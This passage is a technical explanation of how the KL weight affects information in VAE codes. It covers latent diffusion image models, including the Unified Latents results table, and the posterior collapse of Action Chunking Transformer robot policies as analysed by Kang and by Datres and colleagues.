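Li and colleagues offer one reason why a noisier code can help generation. The diffusion model never produces exactly the codes that the encoder would. A decoder trained with noise tolerates these small errors, which may cause a decoder trained only on noiseless codes to fail.

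Their own sweep only partly supports this idea. From β = 0.000001 to β = 2, the noise variance rose from 0.00000001 to 0.19, but the generation FID stayed between 22.9 and 23.3. At β = 8 it rose to 27.5. They then replaced the KL term with a penalty proportional to 1/s², which pushes the noise up directly. The FID fell to 18.9 with a noise variance of 0.06. The KL term at β = 1 had produced almost the same noise variance, 0.07, but an FID of 23.2, so image quality does not depend on the amount of noise alone.

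The balance above shows that the KL term, like the penalty Li and colleagues use, gives less noise to dimensions where T is large. Li and colleagues instead see the KL term as a rigid global constraint, and they attribute the gain to their penalty adapting the noise to the decoder's sensitivity. A more likely explanation is that the KL term also pulls the means towards zero, which their penalty does not.

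The two sweeps also show that little can be inferred from the nominal weight alone. At a weight of 0.0001, Zhang and colleagues' code had a noise variance of about 0.12. Li and colleagues needed a β between 1 and 2, at least 10,000 times as large a weight, to reach the same variance. Their formula does not specify whether the loss sums or averages its errors, and the two systems differ in other ways.

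Generation can also improve much at a fixed KL weight. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues kept the weight at 0.000001 and added a loss that aligns the average code of each image with features from a pretrained image-recognition network. The generation FID fell from 9.52 to 5.77. The KL term cannot produce this kind of improvement because it penalizes the number of nats in a code regardless of their content.

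Losses other than the KL term can also remove information from a code. When Zhang and colleagues first let the diffusion model's loss change the encoder, the codes shrank into a few narrow peaks, which were easy for a diffusion model to predict but no longer held what the decoder needed. The generation FID was 33.95, compared with 13.02 when they trained the two models one after the other. They fixed this by decoding the diffusion model's estimate of each clean code and comparing the result with the original image, which lowered the FID to 5.79.

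### A diffusion model as the decoder

Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Latents (UL)*, note that the decoders in most latent diffusion models do not define a likelihood, so researchers have to choose the KL weight by hand, and its value is a poor guide to how much information the codes hold. In their system, the decoder and the prior are both diffusion models, trained together with the encoder. The encoder adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08. The prior's loss is an upper bound on the information in the code, so a weight near 1 has its usual meaning.

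A diffusion decoder can model images well without a code, and in the ideal analysis the collapse point is then near β = 1. Heek and colleagues avoid collapse by multiplying the decoder's loss by a factor, usually between 1.3 and 1.7. This is equivalent to a KL weight between 0.77 and 0.59, which is consistent with Alemi and colleagues' advice to set β below 1 for strong decoders.

They also give less weight to the decoder's loss at low noise levels, where a diffusion model determines the finest details of an image. Errors in those details then add less to the loss than the nats needed to encode the details, so the decoder generates them and the code holds the coarser content.

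The next table gives their results on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. The two right-hand columns are for a small and a medium diffusion model they trained on the frozen codes.

| Loss factor | Equivalent KL weight | Bits per pixel | PSNR | Generation FID, small | Generation FID, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.035 | 25.7 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.059 | 27.6 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
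| 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.083 | 28.9 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.101 | 29.6 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.116 | 30.1 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

Reconstruction improves with every extra bit in the code, so choosing by reconstruction alone would always lead to the lowest KL weight. Generation doesn't always improve, because the second model has to learn the distribution of everything the code contains. The small model did best with the fewest bits in the sweep, about 9,200 per image. The medium model did best at about 15,500 bits, and its results worsened less than the small model's when the code held more. The best KL weight therefore depends on the capacity of a network trained after the VAE, and the images alone cannot determine it.

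The prior matters too, because the rate includes any mismatch between the prior and the distribution of codes averaged over the data. When Heek and colleagues replaced their diffusion prior with a standard Gaussian, the code used 0.39 bits per dimension instead of 0.079 for similar reconstructions. A diffusion model trained later on those codes gave an upper bound of 0.26 bits per dimension on their information, so at least a third of the 0.39 came from the mismatch. The swap also raised the generation FID from 1.4 to 2.5.

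In another test, they reduced the encoder's fixed noise to about 0.007, a precision at which the prior could no longer estimate the rate accurately. The model moved most of the information into the decoder, and the code fell to 0.008 bits per pixel with the loss factor still at 1.5. The reconstruction FID rose from 0.47 to 28.27. The code nearly emptied at the same KL weight because the loss overestimated the information it carried.

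### Action Chunking Transformers

Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), the policies that Kang tested, learn from human demonstrations. Each prediction covers the next 100 actions, with 14 joint targets per action, so the error is averaged over 1,400 numbers. During training, an encoder also reads the demonstrated actions and produces a 32-dimensional code, which is supposed to capture differences in style between demonstrations. When the robot is working, the encoder cannot run because the future actions do not exist yet, so ACT sets the code to zero.

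The default weight of β = 10 is too high for a useful code. Kang's trained models had an average error of about 0.090. Removing all of that error would lower the loss by only 0.090, while each nat in the code raises it by 10. Any code above 0.009 nats therefore gives a higher loss than an empty one. Recording one fair coin toss takes 0.693 nats, 77 times that limit.

On demonstrations of a robot passing a cube from one gripper to the other, Kang found no active code dimension at any checkpoint from step 50 to step 100,000. In six runs of the original implementation, replacing the codes with zeros or shuffling them between examples changed the error by less than 1%.

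Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, turn the same argument into a general threshold for policies of this kind. Let C be the loss of a model with an empty code. The best model's loss is at most C, and its reconstruction error cannot be negative, so β times its KL is at most C. The code therefore holds at most C/β nats about the actions. If the demonstrations contain K equally common ways of doing a task, a code that identifies the way needs ln K nats, or somewhat less if it may sometimes be wrong. For the code to hold that much information, β can be at most C divided by the number of nats needed. Because C has the same units as the loss, the threshold adjusts to whether the reconstruction error is summed or averaged.

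They tested it on simulated navigation, where a policy sees one picture and plans a whole path around obstacles. With two possible routes and an allowed error of 10%, the code needs 0.368 nats, C was 0.459, and the threshold is 1.25. With four routes and the same allowed error, the code needs 0.951 nats, C was 0.347, and the threshold is 0.365. No run above the threshold reached the required accuracy, but several runs below it also failed.

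A second estimate was more useful in practice. Datres and colleagues trained one model at a low β, where the code kept the routes apart, and divided the code's reduction in error by its KL. This is the ratio in the general collapse criterion, computed for that code. They halved the ratio for safety, which gave 0.125 for two routes and 0.0138 for four. Every run with β below these values succeeded. In the four-route task, the codes formed separate clusters at β = 0.01 and merged into one cloud at β = 0.1.

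The four-route estimate is about 0.028 before halving, so at β = 0.1 the trained code had a higher loss than an empty one. That code contained up to 12.6 nats, nine times what four routes require. A code that used fewer nats could in principle avoid collapse at a higher β, so the estimate is a safe setting, not the collapse point.

With ACT's error of 0.090, the threshold KL weight for telling two equally common behaviours apart nine times in ten is 0.24, about one fortieth of the default weight. Datres and colleagues conclude that the default probably produces policies with only one behaviour per situation, although they did not train ACT.

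The demonstrations may also contain little variation for a code to record. In five standard simulated benchmarks, they contained an estimated average of 1.0 to 1.2 distinct behaviours per situation, and policies without a code remained competitive. But in a real task with two valid behaviours, where a surgical robot could grasp tissue on either side of a protected area, the policy without a code averaged the two options and never succeeded.

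### Why ACT's code stays empty at lower weights

The KL weight alone explains the empty code at β = 10, but the code was just as empty at much lower weights. Kang also trained one model at each of β = 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At β = 0.001, the limit C/β is 90 nats, but the code held at most 0.0021 nats.

A weight of 0.001 is still heavier than it looks. It equals 1.4 on a summed loss, which still has to be converted to nats. Absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, whose negative log-likelihood is the error divided by a scale, plus a constant. With the scale equal to the average error of 0.090, the KL weight in nats is 1.4/0.090, or about 16. An ordinary VAE, with a weight of 1, would correspond to β ≈ 0.00006. The KL weight therefore remains a possible explanation at 0.001, but the condition for keeping a code is no longer severe, because each nat has to lower the average error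 by only 0.001, or 1.1%.

When Kang removed the penalty entirely, the decoder's error was 84% lower with sampled codes than with zeros, so the demonstrations contain information that the decoder can use. But the 84% overstates how much the code helps, because a decoder that has learned to rely on a code performs badly when it receives zeros. Without a penalty, the code can also hold any number of nats, so the result doesn't show that the code would reduce the error by at least 0.001 per nat.

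A more controlled test used demonstrations in which a coin flip decided whether the robot passed the cube high or low. The encoder could infer the choice from the actions, but the decoder had no information about it at the start. Again, no code dimension was active at β = 0.001, 0.01 or 10. A classifier given the noiseless means predicted the choice correctly in 57% to 73% of cases, but the sampled codes hardly helped the decoder.

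Two clusters of codes with means of ±0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.3 could encode this choice, since they almost never overlap. Their KL is 1.2 nats, which adds 0.0012 to the loss at β = 0.001. Without the code, the decoder's average error is at least half the difference between the two versions, so encoding the choice lowers the loss if the versions differ by more than 0.0024 per number, in normalised units. Two visibly different handovers probably differ by more than that during the hidden phase. This suggests that training missed a better solution, although Kang cautions that the experiment does not prove encoding the choice would lower the total loss.

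The clearest sign that the path training takes matters comes from lower weights, where three runs at each weight differed only in their random seed. At β = 0.00001, all three used the code, with error reductions between 75.8% and 83.3%. At β = 0.0001, the reductions ranged from 0.2% to 70.7%, and the KL weight cannot explain why one run ended with a useless code and another did not.

With free bits at the default β, a large enough allowance of unpenalised KL activated up to all 32 dimensions, but the codes still did not reduce the error. Since information within the allowance is not penalised, the KL penalty cannot be what kept the decoder from using it. The cause might be the noise that remains in the codes, or the decoder might have learned to predict the actions before the codes became informative. Giving the encoder the decoder's image features did not help either.

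On PushT, the pushing task where Kang did find a useful code, two of the 32 dimensions were active at β = 0.01, and the code reduced the error by 14.4%. Averaging may again explain part of the difference. PushT actions have two coordinates instead of 14, so a chunk of 100 actions would contain 200 numbers, and β = 0.01 would equal a weight of 2 on a summed loss, compared with 14 for the cube task.

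Kang lists the KL penalty, unequal learning speeds of the encoder and decoder, and sampling noise as possible causes of collapse, without choosing between them. Observing a trained policy cannot distinguish these causes, because each leaves the same empty code. The test suggested earlier for Gaussian decoders, raising β slowly from an informative code and comparing the final losses, could help.

Success rates are even weaker evidence about the code. The original ACT paper reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two tasks from 35.3% to 2%. Kang could not reproduce this drop. Across ten pairs of runs on the original images, policies with the encoder succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than policies without it (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). On the cube task, after longer training on converted images, the success rate was 74.4% with the encoder, 74.2%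 without it, and 74.0% when random noise replaced its output during training.

A code that helps in training can even make the policy worse when the robot acts. At β = 0.00001, where the planted choice was most useful for reconstruction, the policies succeeded less often than those trained without an encoder. When the robot acts, the decoder always receives a code of zero, so a decoder that depends on the code loses that information. For ACT as designed, a KL weight heavy enough to remove all information from the code has a practical advantage, because it trains the decoder to work without that information.
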